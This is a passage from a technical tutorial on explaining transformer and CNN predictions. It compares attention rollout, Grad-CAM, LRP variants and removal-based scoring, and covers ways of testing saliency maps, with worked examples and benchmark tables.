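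Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 5 and 0, and the third is a full stop. In the first layer, the full stop's attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The layer adds the weighted values to the full stop's own value, giving 0 + 0.1 + 4 + 0 = 4.1. If the score depends only on that position, a map over the second layer is (0, 0, 4.1). This map has one cell per token, but it marks only the full stop, which contributed nothing of its own. Gradient times input, calculated at the original tokens with the attention weights held constant, gives (0.1, 4, 0).

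Most models that generate text use causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The first position therefore receives nothing from other positions, and the last can hold information from the whole text. The next token's score depends only on the last position's final state, so a map over the model's final states is zero at every other position.

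### Maps from attention weights

An attention weight shows only how much one position takes from another, and what it takes may not affect the output. People often draw these weights as a map because they already give each token a number, but the map can highlight the wrong tokens. Suppose a classifier's last layer gives a weight of 0.9 to a comma with a value of 0, and 0.1 to the word "awful" with a value of 5. The score for "negative review" is 0.5 and comes entirely from "awful", but the attention map gives the comma nine times as much weight.

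Attention rollout tries to follow the mixing through all the layers. It averages the weights over the heads, adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results together:

rollout = (I + A⁽¹⁾) · (I + A⁽²⁾) · … · (I + A⁽ᴮ⁾)

Block 1 is the one nearest the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same result for every class, because only attention weights enter the formula. Evidence for and against a class also can't cancel. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, adds that rollout treats the flow of information as linear and ignores the network's nonlinear steps.

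Grad-CAM makes the map class-specific by using the gradient of the class score. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last attention layer, using the class token's row of attention weights as the feature map. In the comma example, the derivative of the score with respect to each weight is the value that weight multiplies, so the gradient is (0, 5). Multiplying it by the weights gives (0, 0.5), which is correct. If the software first averages the gradient over positions, as ordinary Grad-CAM does, both weights are multiplied by 2.5 and the comma again scores higher, at 2.25 versus 0.25.

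Even the correct version covers only one layer, so if a class token attends to the full stop from the earlier example, a last-layer map highlights the full stop.

### Chefer and colleagues' propagation through the layers

Chefer and colleagues combine gradients, LRP and rollout. For each block b, they compute the gradient ∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ of the class score with respect to the attention weights and the relevance R⁽ᵇ⁾ that LRP assigns to those weights. They multiply the two entry by entry, keep the positive products, average over the heads and then follow the same procedure as rollout:

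Ā⁽ᵇ⁾ = I + mean over heads of (∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ ⊙ R⁽ᵇ⁾)⁺

C = Ā⁽¹⁾ · Ā⁽²⁾ · … · Ā⁽ᴮ⁾

The class token's row of C is the map.

The LRP part needs corrections for attention and skip connections. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and dividing relevance in the usual way counts the product twice. In the comma example, the weight 0.1 and the value 5 would each get 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, for a total of 1 from a score of 0.5. Skip connections bring back the problem of cancelling signs known from ResNet. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevance totals in both cases. For a skip connection, this gives the same kind of split that Otsuki and colleagues later used, so here too a branch that lowered the value gets positive relevance.

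They tested the method on ViT-base, an image transformer, by masking 10% to 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture. The first two columns show the area under the accuracy curve, and the last shows the overlap with the objects' outlines. All values are percentages.

| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with outline |
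|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM, last attention layer | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last block only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all blocks | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The method gets most of its improvement over Grad-CAM from the last block alone. Following the mixing through the other blocks adds one or two points. Chefer and colleagues draw the same conclusion and attribute the improvement to combining relevance with the gradient.

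For text, they tested their method on BERT, a language model that accepts at most 512 tokens, using film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the verdict. Their method agreed with those passages better than the other methods did, whether they selected the top 10 tokens or the top 80. But this test measures agreement with what people find convincing, which may differ from what BERT used.

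The final map can't show evidence against a class, because the formula drops negative products. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also object in *AttnLRP* that a relevance multiplied by a gradient is closer to a squared relevance than to a share of the score. Chefer and colleagues later simplified the method by replacing R with the attention weights, but their new version still drops negative products.

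### LRP rules for attention

To produce a signed map that divides the score, LRP needs a separate rule for each operation in a transformer. Achtibat and colleagues derive rules for the three operations that are difficult to handle.

The matrix product O = AV is a sum of products A_ji V_ip. Their rule first divides relevance among these products in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value. The attention weight gets

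R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε)

The 2 prevents the double counting. In the comma example, "awful" gets 0.25 through its value, and its attention weight gets the other 0.25.

That second 0.25 has to pass back through the softmax. If x_i are the logits and s_i the resulting weights, raising x_i increases s_i at a rate of s_i(1 − s_i) and lowers every other s_j at a rate of s_i s_j. Multiplying these derivatives by x_i and by R_j/s_j, then adding over j, gives the rule

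R(x_i) = x_i · (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 0. The comma's logit then gets 2.2 × (0 − 0.9 × 0.25), or about −0.5, because it draws attention away from "awful". If both tokens had the same value, the rule would pass nothing back, since the output would be the same however the attention was split.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among the logits. In the example, it receives relevance of 0.25 but gives the logits a total of −0.5. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to an implicit bias, which they argue a softmax has because its outputs aren't zero when all its inputs are. Earlier versions of LRP forced the totals to match, and many were numerically unstable.

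Layer normalisation divides a position's values by their spread, so doubling all the values beforehand barely changes the result. Gradient times input therefore assigns almost no relevance to the values, and the bias absorbs over 99% of it. To avoid this, Achtibat and colleagues treat the spread as a constant and pass relevance through this step unchanged.

In practice, software changes the backward rules at these operations and multiplies the input by the resulting modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this form to a network that forecasts time series, then averages absolute relevance over many inputs to estimate which past values influence a forecast.

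However, "LRP for transformers" can refer to several methods. CP-LRP, which came before AttnLRP, holds the attention weights constant, so "awful" gets the full 0.5 through its value and the comma gets nothing. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

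### How the methods compare on language models

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area is better, and a random order gives an area of about zero. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, they checked whether the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

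| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM, last attention layer | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Chefer and colleagues, later version | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
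| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The new attention rules make little difference on the image transformer. CP-LRP's score rises from 2.53 to 6.06 when the linear layers use the gamma rule, and AttnLRP, which also uses the gamma rule in those layers, scores only 0.13 higher. Achtibat and colleagues kept the epsilon rule for the language models because their maps had no visible noise. The attention rules do make a difference on these models, most of all on Mixtral, which has extra softmax steps that route each token to different parts of the network.

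Grad-CAM does worse than random order on film reviews but finds the answer to 82% of the SQuAD questions. One likely reason is that the answer is a phrase in the text, so the last layer's attention may focus on it, while a verdict on a film builds up over many layers and positions. A last-layer map seems better for finding a quoted passage than for explaining an overall judgement. The SQuAD test assumes that the model used only the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true.

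### Relevance that belongs to a position

A transformer's attention takes no account of word order, so the network has to receive each token's position separately. Some models add a position vector P_i to the token's vector E_i at the input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier forms of LRP lose the relevance that belongs to this position information. They divide it by the epsilon rule:

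R(P_i) = P_i · R(z_i) / (P_i + E_i + ε), where z_i = P_i + E_i

If one component of the token's vector is 3, the position vector adds 1 to it, and the sum has a relevance of 4, then 3 units of relevance belong to the word and 1 to its position. A map that shows only the word's 3 units doesn't conserve the score.

Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary encoding instead, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues collect positional relevance separately in each layer, half from the rotated queries and half from the rotated keys, and add it to the token's total at the end. They report better results than AttnLRP on fine-tuned classifiers, Llama 3 and image transformers. In some cases, positional relevance alone did better than the standard methods.

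That last result suggests that the missing part is more than a small correction. But the final total adds only the positive values, so the totals no longer sum to the score, even though the propagation rules conserve it. Each total also combines evidence from words with evidence from their position. A headline may count because of its words or because it comes first, and distinguishing the two requires separate maps.

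### Which score to explain when the model writes text

A classifier produces one score per class, while a language model produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary at each generation step. The simplest score to attribute is the logit of the token the model generated. The resulting map shows which parts of the input supported that token, including parts that supported other candidate tokens just as strongly.

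Explaining the difference between two tokens' logits removes the support they share. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The logit for "Paris" is 5, with a relevance of 2 for "capital" and 3 for "France". The logit for "Lyon" is 3.5, with 0.5 for "capital" and 3 for "France". The difference is 1.5, all of which goes to "capital". "France" gets 0 because it supports both cities equally, even though it matters for the answer.

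Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP are linear in the score they start from, as long as the rules and the baseline stay fixed, so subtracting one logit's map from another's gives the map of their difference. Chefer and colleagues' method isn't linear, because it discards negative products. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so it measures how much more probable the model made one token than the other.

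Explaining a whole answer is harder because each generated token has its own map. Together, they form a matrix with one row per answer token and one column for every token that came before it, including earlier parts of the answer. For example, suppose a model answers "New York" after reading two sentences:

| Token written | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 4 | 1 | – |
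| "York" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The row for "York" assigns little relevance to the sentences, because "York" follows easily from "New". Anyone who looked only at that row would conclude that the text hardly mattered. The column sums explain the sum of the two logits, but nearly half of their total goes to "New", which the model wrote itself.

For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 300, the full matrix has about 645,000 entries and needs 300 backward passes. With a linear method, one backward pass from the sum of all the chosen logits gives the column sums. Explaining the whole answer first and then computing separate rows for the few words in doubt therefore takes little compute.

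### DEX-AR: a map for each word about a picture

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, work with such a matrix for models that answer questions about images. These models turn an image into tokens, put them before the words of the question, and generate the answer one token at a time. For each generated token, DEX-AR works as follows:

1. At every layer, apply the model's output step to the last position's current state. This gives an early version of the chosen token's logit.
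2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to the last position's attention weights in that layer.
3. For each head, subtract the largest gradient on any text token from the largest gradient on any image token. Use the result as the head's weight, or zero if it is negative.
4. Multiply each head's gradients on the image tokens by its weight, add them over heads and layers, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

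Suppose one head has gradients of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on three image tokens and a maximum of 0.4 on text. Its weight is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Another head has gradients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 on the image tokens and a maximum of 0.8 on text. The difference is negative, so its weight is zero. The weighted sum of the gradients is (0.10, 0.45, 0.05), which becomes (0.125, 1, 0) when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

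DEX-AR explains the whole answer by adding the maps of all the answer's tokens, each multiplied by a weight δ. The weight is the largest image gradient over all heads and layers minus the largest text gradient, or zero if the difference is negative. In the example, δ = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A word such as "the" should usually get a weight near zero because the model can predict it from the other words.

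Bousselham and colleagues tested these weights on answers built from fixed phrases, such as "I see a" and "as well as a", with object names in between. The ratio of attribution on content words to attribution on filler words was 9.2 without either kind of weight, 16.8 with head weights only, 89.3 with token weights only and 96.1 with both.

In real answers, the line between grammatical and visual words is less clear. Bousselham and colleagues list "wearing" among the mainly grammatical words in a sentence about a woman wearing a floral dress, but a picture also shows whether someone is wearing a dress or holding it. The weights can also hide errors. If a model mentions a dog only because dogs often appear in such sentences, the word's weight δ may be zero, and it then adds nothing to the combined map. The weights themselves are worth checking, because a zero for an object's name may indicate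 that the model didn't take it from the picture.

On photographs from PASCAL VOC, DEX-AR's maps for LLaVA-1.5 had a 36% overlap with the objects, compared with 29% for Grad-CAM's. But for PaliGemma, 20% of the DEX-AR map's total fell on the objects, compared with 27% for Grad-CAM, although Bousselham and colleagues describe their method as still ahead on that model. DEX-AR took 0.71 seconds to produce a map, compared with 8.2 seconds for integrated gradients.

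DEX-AR measures sensitivity, so its values aren't shares of a logit. It also starts from the image tokens that the language model receives. In LLaVA, a separate vision transformer has already mixed information between the patches by that point. That transformer belongs to f_pre, the part that the map doesn't explain.

### Adding tokens into sentences

With a long text, people usually want to know which sentence or passage mattered. The token relevances can be combined in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose sentence A both praises and criticises a film, with token relevances of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, while sentence B offers mild praise, with 0.15 and 0.15. Summing the relevances ranks B first, by 0.3 to 0.2, but summing their absolute values ranks A first, by 1.2 to 0.3.

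| Total | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.30 | Which sentence raised the score more on balance? |
| Average per token | 0.07 | 0.15 | Which sentence raised the score more for its length? |
| Largest value | 0.60 | 0.15 | Which sentence has the strongest single piece of evidence for the class? |
| Sum of absolute values | 1.20 | 0.30 | Which sentence has more evidence in either direction? |

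Only the plain sum gives sentence attributions that add up to the same total as the token attributions. But it makes sentence A look like a weak version of B. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately (0.7 and −0.5 for A, 0.3 and 0 for B) avoids this, and readers can still add them to get the plain sum.

Software often makes some of these choices before a person sees any tokens. A token's relevance is a sum over the components of its vector. Components of 0.6 and −0.5 sum to 0.1, but the method of Bakish and colleagues keeps only the 0.6. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2023) averages the relevance of a split word's pieces. Three pieces with 0.2 each then count as 0.2 instead of their sum, 0.6, so rare words, which tokenisers split more often, lose relevance compared with common ones.

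Errors also accumulate over long passages. If each token's relevance has an independent random error of 0.01, the error in the sum over 500 tokens is typically about 0.01 × √500 = 0.22, which is more than the total relevance of sentence A.

Adding up values from a deep layer over a sentence can also credit that sentence with information from elsewhere in the text. For example, the sum is wrong if the full stop at the end of the sentence holds information from the previous paragraph, though it is still right if that information came from the same sentence. Relevance carried back to the input tokens avoids this problem because information hasn't yet been mixed between tokens there.

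Some of the variation comes from training. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned a French language model several times to tell opinion pieces from news, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally accurate, but their maps differed. One model's ranking of words may therefore reflect its training run as much as the task. Adding up the scores in each sentence could give steadier results, since shifts between neighbouring words can cancel out.

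### Scoring passages by removing them

One can also measure a passage's importance directly, by removing it and recording how far the model's score falls. This requires no propagation rules and no choice of how to add up token scores. It also works on a model available only through an online service, if the service returns probabilities, whereas every relevance method needs access to the model's internals.

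The result depends on the removal method. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature with a fixed reference, averaging over many replacements, and averaging over inputs consistent with the remaining features. Deleting a passage of text also shifts every later token's position, which can change the score independently of the passage's content.

*Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of removal for classifiers with causal attention that takes little extra computation, because it uses the forward pass the model already makes. The state after sentence 3 depends only on sentences 1 to 3, so applying the classifier there approximates its prediction for a text that ends at that point. The single-pass method scores each sentence by how much it changes this running prediction. If the running scores after each of four sentences are 0, 2, 2 and −1, the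 second sentence gets 2, the third gets 0 and the fourth gets −3.

This method is weak because it uses only one order. If the third sentence repeats the second, the third gets an attribution of 0 merely because it comes later. Kariyappa and colleagues' multi-pass version masks random sets of sentences, collects the running predictions from every pass, and fits Shapley values to them. Kernel SHAP, the standard way to estimate Shapley values, gets only one prediction from each pass.

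The comparison adds sentences to a fully masked text and tracks the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for film reviews and for a factual consistency task, both with versions of GPT-2. In the table, n is the number of sentences, and compute is measured in forward passes beyond the original one.

| Method | Cost | Reviews, supporting sentences first (higher is better) | Reviews, opposing sentences first (lower is better) | Consistency, supporting first | Consistency, opposing first |
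|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Single-pass | 0 | 0.951 | 0.698 | 0.879 | 0.455 |
| Chefer and colleagues, later version | 1 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.829 | 0.476 |
| CP-LRP | 1 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.468 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2n | 0.959 | 0.688 | 0.811 | 0.547 |
| Multi-pass | 2n | 0.970 | 0.613 | 0.921 | 0.355 |

The single-pass method beats both propagation methods in every column. However, the test masks sentences, which favors the winning methods, because they also mask sentences, over methods that divide the score of the intact text. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, which did better than CP-LRP in Achtibat and colleagues' tests.

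The amount of computation matters more as texts get longer. For a document of 100,000 tokens split into 200 passages, removing each passage once takes 200 forward passes, and a method that needs two per passage takes 400. Removing each token once would take 100,000. With causal attention, the states before a removed passage don't change, so reusing them saves roughly half the work. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an LRP map takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens, when the software recomputes some activations to save memory.

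Memory can still rule out the propagation methods. Rollout and the method of Chefer and colleagues need the attention weights, which number about 262,000 per head for BERT's 512 tokens. For 100,000 tokens, a single head in a single layer has 10 billion attention weights, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Removal needs only ordinary forward passes, which fast software can run without storing these weights.

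Removal and relevance can also disagree because they measure different things. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of disagreement. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the score is 5 if the input contains at least one of them and 0 if it contains neither. Removing one passage at a time gives both a value of 0, although the answer depends entirely on that fact. Their Shapley values are 2.5 each, and a relevance map would also have to assign the 5 units somewhere.

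Removing passages in pairs would reveal the duplication, but 200 passages form 19,900 pairs. If a relevance map first narrows the document to ten passages, only 45 pairs remain.

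## Testing a map at the resolution at which it will be read

Removing part of an input is also the most direct way to check a map made by another method. Some quicker checks can rule out a bad map, so it makes sense to run those first. But every check has its own resolution, which depends on the size of the patches removed, the shape of the reference regions or the measure of similarity. That resolution can determine whether a fine map or a coarse one does better.

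### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, from the output layer downwards, and comparing the map with the original after each step. One of their networks was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps.

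Randomising the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random. For a network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps before and after randomisation were almost identical, so they would not have helped anyone find a fault in that network.

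In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the bird in one photograph was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation, and the ranking of the absolute values still resembled the original. When the signs were kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In the toy network, multiplying any gradient by the input (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1) gives zero in the middle four positions. The test should therefore compare signed values rather than rely on visual inspection alone.

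Grad-CAM's result depended on the measure too. On structural similarity (SSIM), its maps stayed as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM compares two maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in the window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose C₂ is 0.001 and the two maps are unrelated, so their covariance is zero. If both are grainy, with variances of 0.1, the factor is 0.005. If both are smooth, with variances of 0.0001, it is 0.83. An upsampled map barely varies over 5 pixels, which probably explains much of Grad-CAM's high similarity.

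Binder and colleagues also proved that, for maps with fixed average values and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. A meaningless map can therefore get the best possible result, and grainy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

Binder and colleagues also objected to randomising from the top, because strongly active neurons in the untouched lower layers tend to dominate the layers above them. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and the new weights come from a normal distribution around zero. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late convolution left the class scores closely correlated with the originals,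 so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either. They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Two of them had also worked on the criticism. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input and randomises the network from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the z-plus rule. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

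Their "efficient" version needs just two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random copy. It measures each map's complexity ξ as the entropy of a histogram of its values, and calculates

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A faithful map should become more complex, which gives a positive result. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original order. However, no method did best on all the tasks. On some, a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies) or LRP with the epsilon rule, which is reason enough not to choose a method by its rank.

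The histogram also doesn't record where the values are. If randomisation swapped the toy network's output weights so that the score used the last two cells instead of the first two, gradient times input would change from (4.5, 0.5, 0, …) to (0, …, 4.5, 0.5). Its histogram would be identical, so the efficient test would show no change. Grad-CAM's map actually would stay the same, at (2.5, 0, 0, 2.5).

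The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested on real networks changed to some degree, so every method passes a test of whether the maps change at all. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original experiment therefore shows that its maps changed little under those conditions, not that they ignore the weights entirely.

A yes-or-no test still needs a reference for how much similarity arises by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, randomises the weights with five seeds. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps and with the input. As controls, it compares the random models' maps with each other and with the input. If they resemble the input as much as the trained model's map does, that resemblance is not evidence of learning. The controls matter most for coarse maps, because chance correlations are larger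 when there are fewer cells. Two unrelated maps of 49 independent cells typically have a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative, compared with 0.004 for maps of 50,176 independent pixels.

Explaining a different class is an even easier check, because it doesn't require changing the network. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, uses this check alongside weight randomisation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses SSIM to compare the two classes' maps for satellite images, which could make a smooth map look less class-discriminative than it is. Comparing the cells before upsampling avoids this problem.

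A map can pass both checks and still mark the wrong place. Grad-CAM's map changes with the weights and the class, but it marked the part of the image that the VGG with a wall couldn't use. Finding that kind of error requires changing the input.

### Deleting inputs in order of attribution

A deletion test, like those used on FG-CAM and SWAG, removes the inputs with the highest attributions first. If the map is good, the score falls quickly. An insertion test restores the inputs in the same order.

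In the toy network, "removing" an input can mean setting it to zero:

| Inputs removed | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | 5 | 0 |

Removing inputs 1 and 2 separately produces drops in the score that add up to 4.5, but removing them together lowers it by 5. While input 1 is present, input 2 adds 1 through filter A and subtracts 0.5 through filter B. Once input 1 is gone, filter B's cell is zero with or without input 2, so removing input 2 lowers the score by the full 1. A region's effect can therefore differ from the sum of its parts' effects, and measuring it requires removing the whole region at once.

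For the same reason, the effect of deleting a single input may not match its value in a correct attribution. Gradient times input gives input 1 a value of 4.5, although removing it lowers the output by only 4. The two numbers measure different things, but both put input 1 far ahead of input 2.

Grad-CAM makes a different error. It marks the last cell as strongly as the first, although removing the last cell's inputs, 7 and 8, has no effect. The tie also makes the curve depend on chance. The score drops to 0 at once if the software removes the first cell's inputs first, but is still 5 after a quarter of the input has gone if it starts with the last cell's. Coarse maps have many ties, particularly among the zeros that the ReLU leaves, so the test should break them at random and average over several runs.

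### Patch size, replacement values and unnatural inputs

A deletion test cannot check detail finer than the patches it removes. If we remove the toy inputs in pairs, the correct map (4.5, 0.5, 0, …) and the reversed map (0.5, 4.5, 0, …) give the same curve. If we remove the inputs one at a time, the curves differ after the first step, when the score has fallen to 1 with the correct map but only to 4.5 with the reversed map.

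In tests with patches 8 or 15 pixels wide, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 patches with the highest average attribution, which cover at most 4% or 13% of a 224 by 224 image. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP ranked patches better than the gradient methods did, but this doesn't show that the fine lines inside a patch are right.

Removing very small patches, such as scattered single pixels, leaves most of an image's content visible, because neighbouring pixels look much the same. It also adds sharp specks that the network may react to. In a heart trace, replacing single samples creates spikes unlike anything in the training data. It is usually better to replace a stretch as long as the feature being tested, such as one P wave.

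The test can even favour an uninformative map if its pixels are scattered. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed increasing fractions of chest X-rays, in the order given by each map, and measured the area under the curve of the prediction score. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.711, and guided integrated gradients, which take a different path from the baseline to the image, scored 0.735. A random mask scored 0.683, above Grad-CAM at 0.594 and Score-CAM at 0.491. One likely reason is that random pixels show a rough version of the entire X-ray, while Grad-CAM's pixels show only one area. The paper advises caution because the results disagreed with how good the maps looked. The random mask's score is a stronger reason for caution, since it shows that this test gives higher scores to scattered pixels.

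A fairer control has the same shape as the map. For example, one can shift or rotate a Grad-CAM map at random and delete parts of the image in the order it ranks them. If the real map does no better than these copies, its position contains no useful information.

The replacement value matters just as much. Suppose we replace the toy inputs with 1 instead of 0. Replacing input 1 now lowers the score by 3, and replacing input 2 changes nothing because it is already 1. Replacing inputs 3 and 4, which were zero, raises the score by 2 because this "deletion" adds something to an empty part of the input.

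A mild replacement can also miss evidence. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, use a function familiar from integrated gradients, whose output rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat for inputs above 1. Replacing an input of 3 with 2 leaves the output at 1, but replacing it with 0 lowers the output to 0. Blurring can also have little effect. It removes texture and keeps the colours, which makes the picture less unnatural, but the output of a network that recognises an object by its colour may hardly change.

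With any replacement, the score may fall because the input is unlike the network's training data, rather than because the evidence is gone. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, dealt with this by blacking out random rectangles during training. This is a sensible precaution when training a new network, but it doesn't suit one already in use, because retraining would change the network that the map is supposed to explain.

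Remove-and-retrain tests, which Hartley and colleagues used for SWAG, show whether the marked inputs contained information that a network could learn from, but not whether the original network used that information.

Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, ran deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain tests on networks that recognise types of leukaemia from a patient's blood cells. On one dataset, Grad-CAM did best in the deletion and insertion tests and in the retraining test. On the other, LRP was among the best in these tests, while Grad-CAM was not. The networks were right only about two thirds of the time, so the rankings may not carry over to a better network. But the results differed between datasets even with the same research group and type of network, which is a good reason to run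 the tests on one's own data.

Insertion and deletion are best run together, because deletion tends to favour fine maps and insertion coarser ones, as the results for LayerCAM and FG-CAM showed. A researcher who will read single bases or samples should give more weight to deletion in small units. If the researcher will read only regions, removing and restoring whole regions is closer to the intended use.

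### Comparing with annotated regions

When experts have marked where the evidence should be, one can measure how well a map agrees with them. Two of the three common measures are familiar from the tests on photographs: whether the map's highest value falls inside the annotation (the pointing game, or hit rate) and what share of the positive attribution does (attribution localisation). For the third, intersection over union (IoU), one turns the map into a marked region by choosing a threshold. *ReViT-RF*, a study of lung tumours, defines it as

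IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|

where M is the region marked by the map and G is the annotated region. A value of 1 means that they are identical.

IoU can favour either resolution, depending on the target's shape. Suppose the cells of a class activation map are 32 pixels wide. The table compares it with a pixel-level map on two invented targets, assuming that both maps find the right place:

| Target | Coarse map | Fine map |
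|---|---|---|
| Square, 64 by 64 pixels, filling four cells | 1.00 (marks all four cells) | 0.06 (marks the one-pixel outline) |
| Line, 2 by 128 pixels, crossing four cells | 0.06 (marks all four cells) | 1.00 (marks the line) |

The fine map gets 0.06 on the square even if the network used only the outline. A bounding box produces the same bias when the object is thin. A diagonal catheter may cover only a few per cent of the box around it, so a map that marks the whole box scores higher than one that traces the catheter. Blurred or generously drawn annotations also favour coarse maps.

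The pointing game depends less on shape, but it uses only the map's highest pixel, so one noisy pixel can make a fine map fail. A coarse map can fail on a small target even when it picks the right cell, because upsampling puts the peak near the cell's centre and the target may lie in a corner.

Comparing maps at equal marked area removes part of the bias. Suppose a target has 100 pixels. A coarse map marks 400 pixels, including the whole target, and a fine map marks 20, all inside it. Their IoUs are 0.25 and 0.20, but these values mostly reflect how much each map marked. Now suppose we raise the coarse map's threshold and lower the fine map's until each marks 100 pixels, and that 30 of the coarse map's pixels and 60 of the fine map's fall inside the target. The IoUs become 0.18 and 0.43, and the difference comes from where each map's values are highest. Repeating the comparison at several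 areas shows whether the result depends on the area chosen.

A coarse map can't isolate a target smaller than one of its cells, even when the maps are compared at equal area. For such targets, it is better to sum the fine map over the coarse map's cells and check whether both maps rank the target's cell highest. This tests placement separately from detail, which only the fine map can supply.

### Medical images and the human baseline

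The best-known medical benchmark of this kind is Saporta and colleagues' *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients, on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. They also measured how well human experts did at the same task, which matters because two radiologists rarely outline a lesion identically, so even an excellent map wouldn't reach an IoU of 1.

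Grad-CAM generally located the conditions better than the other methods, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM also did better when the network was more confident.

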